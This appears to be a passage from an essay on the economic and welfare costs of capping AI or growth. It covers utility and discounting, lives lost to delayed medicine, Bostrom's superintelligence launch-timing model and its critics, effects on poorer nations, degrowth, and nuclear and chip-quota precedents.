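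The effect of income on happiness was small. The correlation between happiness and log income was 0.09, and median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Kahneman and Deaton had found that a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much to happiness as whether it was a weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache.

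Even the levelling-off is in doubt. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, notes that the joint analysis assumed a threshold at $100,000 instead of estimating one. When he estimated the curve's shape from the data, he found no strong evidence of flattening, and few people in the sample earned more than $200,000. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, make the more basic objection that the analysis compares different people without adjusting for other differences between them. Healthy people may both earn more and feel better, in which case a raise would improve people's happiness less than the comparison suggests.

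If a point on a happiness scale always represents the same amount of welfare, a straight-line relationship between happiness and log income implies that γ is 1. That relationship can't hold indefinitely. At 0.66 points for each 2.7-fold rise in income, a century of 10% growth would add more than six points to a ladder with only ten steps. People might reinterpret the ladder as their lives improved, but then the surveys couldn't show whether they were better off.

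Attitudes to risk are a separate guide to γ. Someone with γ at 1 would accept a coin toss that either doubles their consumption for life or cuts it by up to half. With γ at 2, the largest cut they would accept is a third, and with γ at 3 it is about a quarter. Many people would probably refuse to risk half their consumption, which suggests a γ above 1. Lucas reports that economists use values from 1 to 4. Jones adds that with γ at 1 or below, a society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption, a result he finds unappealing.

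The wellbeing data therefore support logarithmic utility over the range of incomes they cover, but not far beyond it. A century of 2% growth would raise average American consumption to about $290,000, near the edge of that range, so the factor of 2.7 for the zero-growth cap is fairly credible. The factor of 148 depends on each doubling of consumption adding the same amount of welfare, even past $500 million a year. No survey supports that, and a γ of 2 or 3 seems a safer assumption for the 10% path.

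### Where the estimates go wrong

Estimates of lost prosperity often project GDP per head and mistakenly treat it as everyone's income. Between 1972 and 2006, American GDP per head rose 93% while average happiness stayed flat or fell slightly. Stevenson and Wolfers found that the average of log household income, which better reflects what most households gained, rose by the equivalent of only about 25%. Much of the growth had gone to the richest households. Part of the gap also comes from different price indices and shrinking households, so the 25% figure somewhat understates the gain per person.

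The estimated loss from a cap depends on which growth rate is used. With logarithmic utility, consumption would have to be 2.6 times as high to compensate for losing growth at the GDP rate of 1.9% a year, but 1.4 times as high at the household rate of about 0.65%. Output also includes investment, so an economy that put most of its output into new data centres and robots could grow 10% a year for some time before people consumed much more.

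New goods cause an error in the other direction. Income figures best capture people's ability to buy more of the same things, but much of the benefit of growth comes from things that nobody could buy before. In 1900, nobody could buy a telephone call across the Atlantic at any price. Economists can treat a good that doesn't exist yet as one whose price is too high for anybody to pay. When it appears, people gain the difference between the most they would pay and what they do pay, and statisticians often miss much of that gain.

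If new goods added one uncounted percentage point of growth a year (an invented figure), true growth would be 3% rather than 2%, and the factor for the zero-growth cap would rise from 2.7 to 4.5 with γ at 1, or from 2.0 to 2.5 with γ at 2. New kinds of goods might even raise the upper limit on welfare, if that limit exists mainly because people would tire of having more of the same goods. A cap on technology could then reduce welfare by more than an estimate based on lost income would indicate.

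The discount rate can determine the answer regardless of the cap's details. The next table shows the factor for the zero-growth cap compared with 2% growth.

| Total discount rate | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 2% | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 7.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 485 million | 21 | 6.4 |

The discount rate can also change which cap is worse. At 2% with logarithmic utility, the AI-only cap reduces welfare more than the tenfold ceiling does. Below roughly 1%, the tenfold ceiling is worse because the AI-only cap allows growth to continue.

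Jones's 2% discount rate is the sum of a 1% death rate and a 1% rate of impatience from which he has already subtracted the birth rate. If the birth and death rates are equal, they cancel out, and the full 2% is a preference for welfare that comes sooner. One person might reasonably be that impatient about their own life, but such impatience is much harder to justify in an authority choosing on behalf of people not yet born.

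An assessor has to apply the same discount rate to the catastrophe as to the cap. Extinction would end every later year of life, so a lower rate increases the estimated loss from extinction as well as the loss from the cap. In Jones's model, as the rate approaches zero, the risk of extinction worth accepting for extra consumption alone also approaches zero. A low discount rate can therefore strengthen the case for the zero-growth cap, even though it makes the cap look ruinous in the table.

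## Putting a value on delayed medicine and science

With γ at 2, even unlimited consumption would raise a year's welfare only from 6 to 7. Without discounting, someone with 40 years left to live would gain as much from about 6.7 extra years at today's income as from unlimited consumption for those 40 years. Better medicine might well add more years than that, so a cap could do more harm by delaying cures than by keeping people poorer.

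### Deaths during a delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other tragedies, or about 62 million a year. A year's delay should be counted as causing only the deaths that the withheld medicine would have prevented, rather than all 62 million, and a medicine prevents no deaths until it has passed its trials and reached patients.

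Suppose advanced AI would lead to treatments that cut deaths by a quarter. Research and trials take ten years, and the treatments then spread evenly across the world over the next ten. If a cap delays the start of this work by ten years, and deaths would otherwise stay at 62 million a year, the results are as follows.

| Years from now | Deaths prevented without the cap | Deaths prevented with the cap | Extra deaths |
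|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–20 | 78 million | 0 | 78 million |
| 20–30 | 155 million | 78 million | 78 million |

The ten-year cap causes about 155 million deaths, a quarter of the headline figure, or 15.5 million for each year of delay. None of the deaths occur while the cap is in force, so a government looking for harm during those ten years would find none.

Medicine only postpones death, so it is better to count years of life. If each of those 15.5 million people would have lived another ten years, a one-year delay means losing 155 million years of life. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, which is Jones's ratio for the United States, the loss is equivalent to everyone in the world giving up about 11% of one year's consumption.

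Cutting the risk of dying by a quarter raises life expectancy by only about three years, because an adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years of age. A cut of a quarter gives each adult the risk of someone about 3.3 years younger.

The same rule gives rough figures for the three sample caps. Suppose death rates at every age fall 1% a year with ordinary research and 3% a year with advanced AI, and stop falling when growth stops. These rates are invented. The table shows the results after 50 years.

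| | Death rates, as a share of today's | Gain in life expectancy | Years of life lost to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 22% | 17.6 years | – |
| AI-only cap | 61% | 5.8 years | 11.8 |
| Zero-growth cap | 100% | 0 | 17.6 |
| Tenfold ceiling | 48% | 8.4 years | 9.1 |

The tenfold ceiling looked mild when only consumption counted, but here it also shortens a life of about 91 years by a tenth.

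That is probably too pessimistic, because a ceiling on income need not stop medical research. Hall and Jones argued in 2007, as Bostrom notes, that richer societies spend a growing share of income on health because extra consumption adds less and less to welfare, while an extra year of life keeps its value. People ten times as rich as today could keep shifting money from cars and holidays to medical research for a long time. If the ceiling were on technology instead, that money would buy much less medical progress.

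### How much AI speeds up medicine and science

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects a far greater acceleration than the one in the table. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* describes the central vision of Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade. If discoveries arrived at an even pace, a cap that held progress to its ordinary speed would delay them by 45 years on average, and the last of them by 90.

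Most of the harm from that delay would be lower incomes or shorter lives. An assessor who has already counted those losses should add a separate sum for science only to cover the value of knowledge for its own sake. Many people would care about waiting an extra 45 years to learn what dark matter is, but there is no reliable way to price that wait from markets or surveys.

The evidence so far is stronger for the early stages of research than for the late ones. In 2025 Google tested a system called AI co-scientist on a question about how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria. In two days the system proposed an explanation that a team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing and had not yet published. However, the team's earlier papers contained part of the answer.

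Also in 2025, Insilico Medicine published trial results for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. AI helped find both the drug's target in the body and the molecule. Over 12 weeks, the volume of air that patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups and mainly tested safety, so it cannot show whether the drug lengthens life.

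Jayatunga and colleagues found in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) that some 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs had passed the first phase of human trials, which mostly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In the second phase, where a drug first has to work against a disease, about 40% succeeded, which is roughly normal. The sample was small, but the results suggest that AI was already good at designing molecules and not yet better than people at choosing which biological processes to target.

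Clinical trials limit the benefit of faster discovery. If a drug needs five years of laboratory work and seven years of trials and approval, doing the laboratory work ten times faster cuts the total from 12 years to 7.5. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of human-level generality would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need extensive trials and then more time to reach the whole world.

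Some trials can go much faster. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. The trials soon had enough cases to compare because infections were so common. But a treatment that slows ageing might need decades of follow-up, unless researchers find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts how long people will live.

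AI could also help by reducing the number of trials that fail. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If better predictions raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would yield twice as many medicines. Raising the success rate probably matters more than speeding up laboratory work. The main reason to doubt that AI can do this is that drugs developed with its help have had ordinary results in phase II trials.

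### What people would pay for longer lives

Economists price longer life by asking how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying, and how much they would enjoy the added years. In *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006), Murphy and Topel calculated that gains in life expectancy after 1970 had added about $3.2 trillion a year to American national wealth, or about half of GDP. They valued a 1% reduction in cancer deaths at about $500 billion.

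Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, in *The economic value of targeting aging* (2021), studied treatments that slow ageing itself, so that people live longer and stay healthy for longer. Using American data, they valued a one-year gain in life expectancy from slower ageing at $38 trillion and a ten-year gain at $367 trillion. Curing a single disease is worth less, because someone who survives cancer at 80 can still develop heart disease or dementia.

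These sums are the value of having the treatments at all. A permanent cap might forfeit the entire amount, whereas a temporary cap postpones it. At a discount rate of 2%, a one-year delay costs about $750 billion for the one-year gain and about $7.2 trillion for the ten-year gain, or roughly a quarter of annual American GDP. People who die during the delay lose their whole share.

Research on drug approval gives an idea of the harm that delays have done. In 1992 the United States began charging drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers at the Food and Drug Administration, which committed to faster decisions in return. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the earlier access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 life years. Their extreme upper bound for the life years lost to drugs approved under the new system and later withdrawn for safety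 reasons was 56,000.

So faster drug approval can save more lives than it takes, even when it lets some dangerous drugs through. But those drugs harmed only the people who took them, and regulators could withdraw them, whereas a mistake with advanced AI might be impossible to reverse. The 155 million life years in the worked example are also 500 times Philipson's higher estimate, so the example assumes a far larger medical advance than an ordinary batch of new drugs.

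### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom weighs the deaths that would occur during a delay against the danger of going ahead with superintelligence. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who already exist or will exist regardless of the decision. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

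In the simplest version, humanity either launches a superintelligence now or never does. People today have about 40 years left on average. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a yearly risk of death of about 0.07%, and if medicine could hold everyone at that level for life, they would live about 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

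(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. The general condition is:

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

Here m0 and m1 are the yearly risks of death, and q0 and q1 the quality of life, before and after a successful launch. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing proved hard to treat, people would have 60 years left instead of 40, and the cutoff would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the cutoff would be 67%.

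Many published estimates of the danger are lower than either figure. Scher and colleagues quote a 2023 estimate of 20% from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and one of 10–25% from Amodei. Both are probabilities of catastrophe in general, which is broader than extinction. Someone who accepted these estimates and cared only about the life expectancy of people alive today would oppose a permanent AI-only cap even if the gain were just 20 years.

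The 1,400-year figure is calculated from death rates, and no treatment yet comes close to producing it. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* points out that neither Bostrom's paper nor a later interview offers clinical evidence that such lifespans are achievable. In the interview, he called the figure "maybe" a conservative lower bound. Whether medicine can stop the risk of death from rising with age matters much more than the exact number, because a post-launch life expectancy of 400 years would still give a cutoff of 90%.

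A temporary cap needs a different calculation, because safety researchers can use the time. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe shrinks by a fixed percentage every year. Waiting reduces the danger of the launch, but 2.5% of the people now alive die each year before they can benefit. On these assumptions, life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to:

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + s)

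Here s is the continuous rate of safety progress. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, s is about 0.105 and the launch should come when the risk falls to about 19%. The table gives the best delay for several starting points.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No delay | 0.7 years | 2.6 years |
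| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

Delays are short when safety work is finished quickly, but they can also be short when it goes so slowly that waiting achieves little. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its current level each year, waiting a year lowers it by only half a percentage point.

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. In the case with a 50% initial risk and 10% progress, the best delay is 9.4 years.

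- Discounting future years at 3% lengthens the delay to 11.3 years, because most of the centuries that a successful launch would add are far away.
- If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the delay shortens to 6.7 years. People who discount the future want the better life sooner.
- If each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, the delay lengthens again, to about 8.4 years.

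For the last step, Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. This curvature applies to years of life and is separate from the γ for consumption. It implies that doubling a person's remaining years makes them about 1.7 times as valuable, so the person would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Without discounting, it would lower the cutoff for an immediate launch only from 97% to about 93%.

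It is hard to know whether that curvature is right for lives of many centuries, because health economists have asked people only about ordinary lifespans. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, observes that the desire to live is one of the few that do not diminish as we satisfy them. Scott, Ellison and Sinclair's figures also show little decline in the value of extra years, with ten worth almost ten times as much as one.

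The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety work to advance fastest after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it in their work. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years. The AI-only cap instead stops development before such a system exists, when he expects each year of waiting to improve safety less.

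### Objections to the model

Haggstrom, who has long worked on the risks of advanced AI, finds the paper reckless. He objects that it leaves out future people, treats existing people as if they cared almost only about their own wellbeing, and never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble.

Haggstrom doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. By the formula, people who cared only about their own future would refuse that risk only if they thought a life of many centuries was at most about 1% better than an ordinary one. Few people can think that. More likely, they also care about other things, such as their children, their country or the survival of humanity,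 most of which the model leaves out.

Bostrom thinks that people's concerns for their relatives roughly cancel out, because an old person may want a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, while the grandchild may want an earlier one for the sake of the grandparent. This argument covers only people who are alive now, so it does not address a wish that humanity should continue.

Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model then treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. The first may be even worse, because the second leaves survivors who could have descendants.

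Bostrom replies that the simple model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. He adds that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology proceed, and that the lottery would leave the survivors and the dead with extremely unequal lives. These last two points explain why the lottery seems worse than the gamble, but not why the gamble is tolerable. In his more elaborate models, launching is still optimal at high levels of risk. For example, if the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when there is still a 32% chance that everyone will die.

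The most damaging objection is the neglect of future people, because giving them even a little weight changes the best launch date so much. In the case just described, life expectancy at the best launch date is about 774 years. If people would give up a tenth of that for the sake of later generations, leaving about 696 years, they could wait about 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall to 16%.

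Bostrom says he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but he thinks it is worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible moral view. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he noted that he had set aside the analysis that counts future people and might never write it. He also argues that governments already put far more weight on their living citizens than on people who might exist in the distant future. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that the risk of extinction does not exempt AI from the methods used to judge other policies.

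The value of longer lives also depends on their effect on future people, because longer lives leave room for fewer births if the Earth can support only so many people. *Life Extension versus Replacement* (2008) points out that theories that care only about total welfare and equality favor extending lives or creating new ones according to which produces more welfare. On such a view, a delay in medicine does less harm than the price studies suggest, because new people would enjoy some of the years that the dead lose.

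Bostrom also does not estimate how likely people are to live much longer without superintelligence, though he examines what would follow if death rates dropped. Suppose there were a one-in-five chance that ordinary research would give people now alive the same 1,400 years. Their life expectancy without superintelligence would then be 312 years, and the cutoff for launching now would fall from 97% to 78%. One in five may be far too high under the zero-growth cap, but it is less implausible under a cap that does not restrict medicine.

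### Exempting medical research

Exempting medicine could prevent part of the loss. In the sample figures, the AI-only cap slows the yearly fall in death rates from 3% to 1%. If exempt systems made up half of that difference, death rates would fall 2% a year, and after 50 years life expectancy would be 5.9 years lower than without the cap, instead of 11.8 years lower.

Successful exempt research would also make a longer cap easier to justify. If it halved the yearly risk of death, people would have 80 years left on average instead of 40, and fewer would die while they waited. Bostrom's formula would then give a best delay of 15 years instead of nine in the case with a 50% initial risk and 10% progress. The old and the sick would gain most from the exemption, since they have the least time to wait.

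How much an exemption would save depends on the kind of AI that medicine needs. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^22 FLOP to train, so the draft treaties would allow it without an exemption. Newer biological models are larger. ESM3, which designs proteins, took about 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the proposed ceiling, and Evo 2, which was trained on DNA, took roughly twice as much. A cap without an exemption would therefore block some of the most specialised medical tools.

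An authority could probably exempt models of this kind without much danger from general AI. It could check that the training data consisted of proteins or DNA and that the finished model did nothing else. But a model that designs useful proteins may also help someone design a toxin or a virus, so the authority might have to keep the model in a guarded facility and release only the molecules that passed its review.

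The exemption is much harder to enforce for AI that does research the way a scientist does, because a system with such general abilities could also work on better AI. Amodei's compressed century depends on such systems, so an exemption narrow enough to enforce would probably exclude most of the acceleration he predicts.

The same chips can simulate a protein or train a language model, so an inspector who measured only a data centre's electricity use and number of operations could not tell which was happening. The authority would have to examine the programs and data, which hospitals and drug companies would have good reasons to keep private.

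Diverting even a small share of the computing power allotted to medicine could defeat the cap. If the authority gave medical researchers 10^26 FLOP a year, someone who diverted 1% of it would have 10^24, enough for a training run at the draft treaties' limit. The authority could guard against this by giving medicine a smaller allowance, but that would delay more treatments. It could instead run the research itself in a few facilities, but then a single organisation would choose which diseases to study.

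## What a cap does to poorer nations

Living standards in the United States are about 50 times higher than in the least developed nations, according to Jones. If a cap held everyone at today's level, an average American would go on consuming about $40,000 a year, and someone at a fiftieth of that, $800. The poorer person would lose the chance to escape poverty, whereas the American would miss out on extra comfort.

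### Frozen rank

Poor countries can grow faster than rich ones because much of what they need already exists. They can copy machines, seeds and medicines instead of inventing them, and a new power station usually adds more to output in a country that has few. Economists call this catch-up growth. How long it takes depends on the size of the gap and on how much faster the poorer country grows:

years to catch up = ln(leader's income / follower's income) / difference in growth rates

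A country with a tenth of the leader's income catches up in about 115 years if it grows two percentage points faster than the leader. It would need 69 years if it started at a quarter of the leader's income and 196 years if it started at a fiftieth.

If an authority caps each nation's income at its present level, poorer nations never catch up with richer ones. Each nation keeps the rank it held on the day the cap took effect, even if it was poor only because it had just come through a civil war.

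How a cap is defined can matter as much as how high it is. Suppose the tenfold ceiling lets each nation reach ten times its own present income. A country at a tenth of the leader's income would end up as rich as the leader is today, but the leader would still be ten times richer. Now suppose the ceiling is the same for everyone, at ten times the leader's present income, and every country grows 10% a year. The poorer country reaches the ceiling after 48 years, 24 years behind the leader. Without a cap, the leader would stay ten times richer. A common ceiling can therefore make nations more equal than free growth would, because the leader has to stop growing while poorer countries catch up.

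Poorer nations can still catch up under the AI-only cap, and its effect on them depends on who would have benefited from AI. The World Bank's *Navigating a Cloudy Outlook* warns that developing economies without the right conditions for adopting AI widely risk falling further behind. Suppose a country starts with a tenth of the leader's income. Without the cap, the leader would grow 10% a year and the poorer country 6%. With the cap, they would grow 2% and 4%. After 50 years, the poorer country would have 26% of the leader's income with the cap and less than 2% without it, but its people would be 2.6 times as rich without the cap as with it. The survey evidence that rank affects happiness concerns people's rank within their own country, so most people in the poorer country would probably be better off without the cap, even though they would be much further behind the leader.

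An authority that fears rivals to its monopoly on force also has a special reason to hold back poor but populous countries. A state's power depends largely on its total output, which is income per person multiplied by population. India has more than four times as many people as the United States, so it would match American output with less than a quarter of American income per person. A small country such as Rwanda could become as rich per person as Switzerland without threatening that monopoly. An authority that limited only potential rivals might therefore spare most poor countries and still hold back a large share of the world's poor people.

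### Are poor countries catching up?

National caps do more harm to countries that would otherwise have gained on richer ones. For much of the twentieth century, poor countries as a group didn't gain on rich ones. *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, 2021) found that they had been catching up slowly since the mid-1990s, mainly because their growth had become faster and steadier. *Converging to Convergence* also finds that poor countries have been catching up since 2000, but attributes part of the change to slower growth in the richest countries. A cap that slowed only the richest countries would narrow the gap in the same way, without making anyone in a poor country richer.

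The poorest countries may have done little of the catching up with richer ones. *(In)stability in the Dynamics of the Cross-Country Distribution of Income Per Capita* (2025) attributes the evidence of catching up to changes in middle- and high-income countries rather than to gains in low-income ones. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2026) titled a later essay *We Were Wrong About Convergence*.

The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) says that developing economies other than China and India are on course to lose nearly a decade of convergence with advanced economies. About half of all developing economies have failed to narrow the gap since 2019. Between 2019 and 2025, the gap in income per person between low-income and advanced economies widened by about 10%, according to the World Bank. The World Bank's *Global recovery* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of developing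 economies still have lower incomes per person than before the pandemic.

BusinessDay, using World Bank figures from January 2026, puts income per person in developing economies at 12% of the level in advanced economies and its growth at 3% a year. If income per person in advanced economies grows 1.5% a year, catching up will take about 140 years. The Bank expects income per person in low-income countries to grow about 2.7% a year in 2026–28. At that pace, a country with a fiftieth of the leader's income would need more than 300 years.

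India's prospects are much better. The Bank forecasts growth of 6.6% for India in 2026 and 2.2% for the United States. After adjusting for prices, the average Indian has roughly an eighth of the average American's income. If income per person kept growing four percentage points a year faster in India than in the United States, it would reach the American level in about 52 years, though very few countries have kept up such a difference in growth for so long.

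On these figures, a freeze would take the most from India and countries like it, and less from countries that are stagnating. But a stagnating country can start to grow, as India did. The Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, calls the 2020s a lost decade for far too many developing economies but thinks prospects for the 2030s are bright. AI is one of the three forces he expects to help, so even the AI-only cap could weaken those prospects.

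### Sharing a cap

If the authority limits a world total, such as all income or all compute, it must also decide how to divide it. It could do so in several ways:

- **By present holdings.** Each nation keeps what it has. This requires no payments and no cuts, but it freezes every nation's rank.
- **Equally per head.** Each nation's share depends on its population. Poor nations can grow up to the average, while rich ones must shrink.
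- **By tradable permits.** Nations buy and sell the right to use part of the total. If the authority gives out the first permits by present holdings, a poor nation that wants to grow must pay a rich one to shrink. If it gives them out per head, rich nations must pay poor ones to stay as they are.
- **With transfers.** Production stays where it is, and rich nations hand over part of their income.

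Suppose half the world's people have the average American income, set at 1, and the other half have 0.25. With γ at 2 and Jones's constant of 7, a year's welfare is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 for the richer half and 3 for the poorer. In the table, permits are first divided equally per person. The poorer half cannot yet produce as much as its permits allow, so it sells the spare ones for half the value of the extra output they allow.

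| Rule | Income of richer half | Income of poorer half | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present holdings | 1 | 0.25 | 4.5 |
| Present holdings, and the richer half gives away a tenth | 0.9 | 0.35 | 5.0 |
| Equal permits, with trade | 0.81 | 0.44 | 5.2 |
| Equal shares | 0.625 | 0.625 | 5.4 |
| No cap on the poorer half, which catches up | 1 | 1 | 6.0 |

Sharing income equally would achieve three-fifths of the gain from catching up, without any growth in the world total. Transferring a tenth of the richer half's income to the poorer half would achieve about a third of that gain. The richer half would lose only 0.1 units of welfare each, and the poorer half would gain 1.1 each.

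The gift in the table is 8% of that world's income, but development aid has recently been less than 0.3% of world GDP, according to *The Global Justice Platform* (Bothe, Chancel and colleagues, 2026). Unless the authority makes rich nations share, the result will probably be close to the table's first row.

The equal-shares row is also somewhat optimistic. It assumes that people in rich nations would keep producing as much even though the authority took away much of what they earned. And if the authority capped total income instead of income per person, population growth of a quarter would force average income down by a fifth.

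Jones's calibration fails at low incomes whether γ is 2 or 3. When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American level, or about $5,700 a year. An assessor can still use the calibration to compare different ways of treating the same people, but should not use it unadjusted to value the lives of the world's poorest.

Logarithmic utility is one possible adjustment. If it is calibrated to give the same value to an average American's year of life, it stays positive down to about $100 of consumption a year. Average welfare in the example is then 5.3 if the authority freezes incomes, 5.5 if it shares them equally and 6.0 if the poorer half catches up. The order is unchanged, but sharing now achieves only about a third of the gain from catching up, so the case for sharing instead of growth depends heavily on γ.

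### Milanovic and Hickel on halting world growth

The closest real debate is about degrowth, the idea that rich economies should produce and consume less to protect the environment. The economist Branko Milanovic posted an essay against it in 2017, which a collection of his writing has since reprinted. In it, Milanovic (2025), in *The Illusion of "Degrowth" in a Poor and Unequal World*, asks what would happen if the world fixed its total output at the present level. This would be a zero-growth cap on the world as a whole, though for a different purpose. His arithmetic goes like this:

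1. If the distribution of income stays the same, about 15% of people remain below $1.90 a day permanently, and about a quarter remain below $2.50.
2. If everyone is to have the median after-tax income of Western countries, about $14,600 a year, the world must produce 2.7 times as much as it does.
3. If total output may not rise, the most that everyone can have is the world average, about $5,500 a year.
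4. The 27% of people who are above that average, most of them in the West, must then lose almost two-thirds of their income. The richest 5% must lose 84%.

Milanovic imagines factories, trains and schools running for a third of their normal time. He thinks no such plan would find political support anywhere, and he would rather tax the goods that cause the most emissions.

The anthropologist Jason Hickel, whose emails had prompted the essay, replied in *Why Branko Milanovic is Wrong about De-Growth* (2017) and again in *Degrowth* (2020), both on the website Resilience. He denies that the world average income is miserable. He says it was $17,600 of GDP per head, and that some countries do well on health, education, nutrition and life satisfaction with as little as $10,000. Portugal has better social outcomes than the United States with 65% less GDP per head. Hickel also says that degrowth would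 cut advertising, arms and large cars, while public services and renewable energy could grow.

Hickel also argues that growth reaches the poor too slowly. He reports that even in the fairest recent period, the poorest 60% of people received only 5% of the new income. At that rate, it would take 207 years to bring everyone above $5 a day.

The two averages differ largely because Milanovic's $5,500 is income after tax, in 2011 prices, while Hickel's $17,600 is GDP, which also includes investment and public services. An equal share of world output would therefore provide more than Milanovic's figure suggests if governments kept schools and hospitals running, but households would have far less than $17,600 to spend.

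Hickel is right that people can live well on much less than an American income. But Portugal and Costa Rica, two of his examples, use medicines and machines that richer economies helped develop. A global cap could slow the research that produces such advances, so the success of a few countries is weaker evidence about what would happen if every country stopped growing. His 207-year estimate also assumes that the poor's share of growth never rises.

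Choosing which industries to shrink is another difficulty for a protective monopoly. Hickel's plan needs somebody to decide that clinics may expand but advertising may not. A minimal singleton would not make such decisions, and an income limit alone would not move anyone from advertising into nursing.

Milanovic's political objection is weaker against a singleton, which could impose equal shares without winning a vote. But an authority that could take 84% of the income of the world's richest people could also keep the money instead of redistributing it.

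A more recent plan would nearly stop growth in rich countries while poor ones caught up. *Global Justice Report* (Chancel, Dietrich and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every country should reach an average income of €5,000 per person a month by 2100, which would close a 16-fold gap. Average income in Sub-Saharan Africa is now about €280 a month, so it would have to grow about 3.9% a year for 75 years. In Europe and North America it is already €4,000–4,500, so it could grow only about 0.2% a year.

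Reason's *The War on Economic Growth Is a War on the Poor* (2026) objects that no poor country has ever achieved decent living standards without first getting richer. That is a strong objection to freezing every nation at its present income, but this plan would make Sub-Saharan Africa about 18 times richer. A bigger worry is that the plan requires 3.9% annual growth, well above the 2.7% the World Bank expects for low-income countries in the next few years.

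Narrow limits are also better than broad ones by the plan's calculations. Bothe and colleagues find that a world with an average income of €60,000 a year could end up cooler than one with €15,000, if people in the richer one worked fewer hours, changed their diets and spent more of their income on education and health. The type of goods and services people produce can therefore matter more than the amount. If the danger comes from a few uses of compute, limiting those uses could similarly provide more safety than limiting income, and would do much less harm to poor countries.

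### Nuclear weapons and chip quotas

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, sets worldwide limits that bind some states much more tightly than others. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their nuclear weapons for the time being but promised not to help others acquire them. All other members promised never to acquire such weapons and to let international inspectors check their nuclear material.

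Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for two main promises. They could use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, with help from countries that already had it, and all members would negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The treaty set no deadline for disarming, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, but the five members recognised by the treaty as nuclear-weapon states all still have nuclear weapons. The other members have complained for decades that they kept their commitments and the five did not.

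India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, largely because it considered the treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states discriminatory. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four now have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not officially confirm it. An unequal limit can therefore protect states but also give them a grievance, although most countries have kept to this one.

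Poorer countries could still catch up with richer ones under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea ratified it in 1975, when it was still fairly poor, and has since become one of the world's richer countries. It could do so because a country doesn't need nuclear weapons to build ships or televisions. A limit on AI chips is different because armies, banks and hospitals can all use the same chips.

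The United States briefly adopted a system of national chip quotas. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a rule on exports of advanced AI chips. It divided countries into three groups:

- The United States' 18 closest partners, such as Britain and Japan, could buy chips without a national quota.
- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy almost none.
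- Most other countries could each buy the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s up to 2027. A government could double its quota by aligning its policies on chip exports and security with those of the United States.

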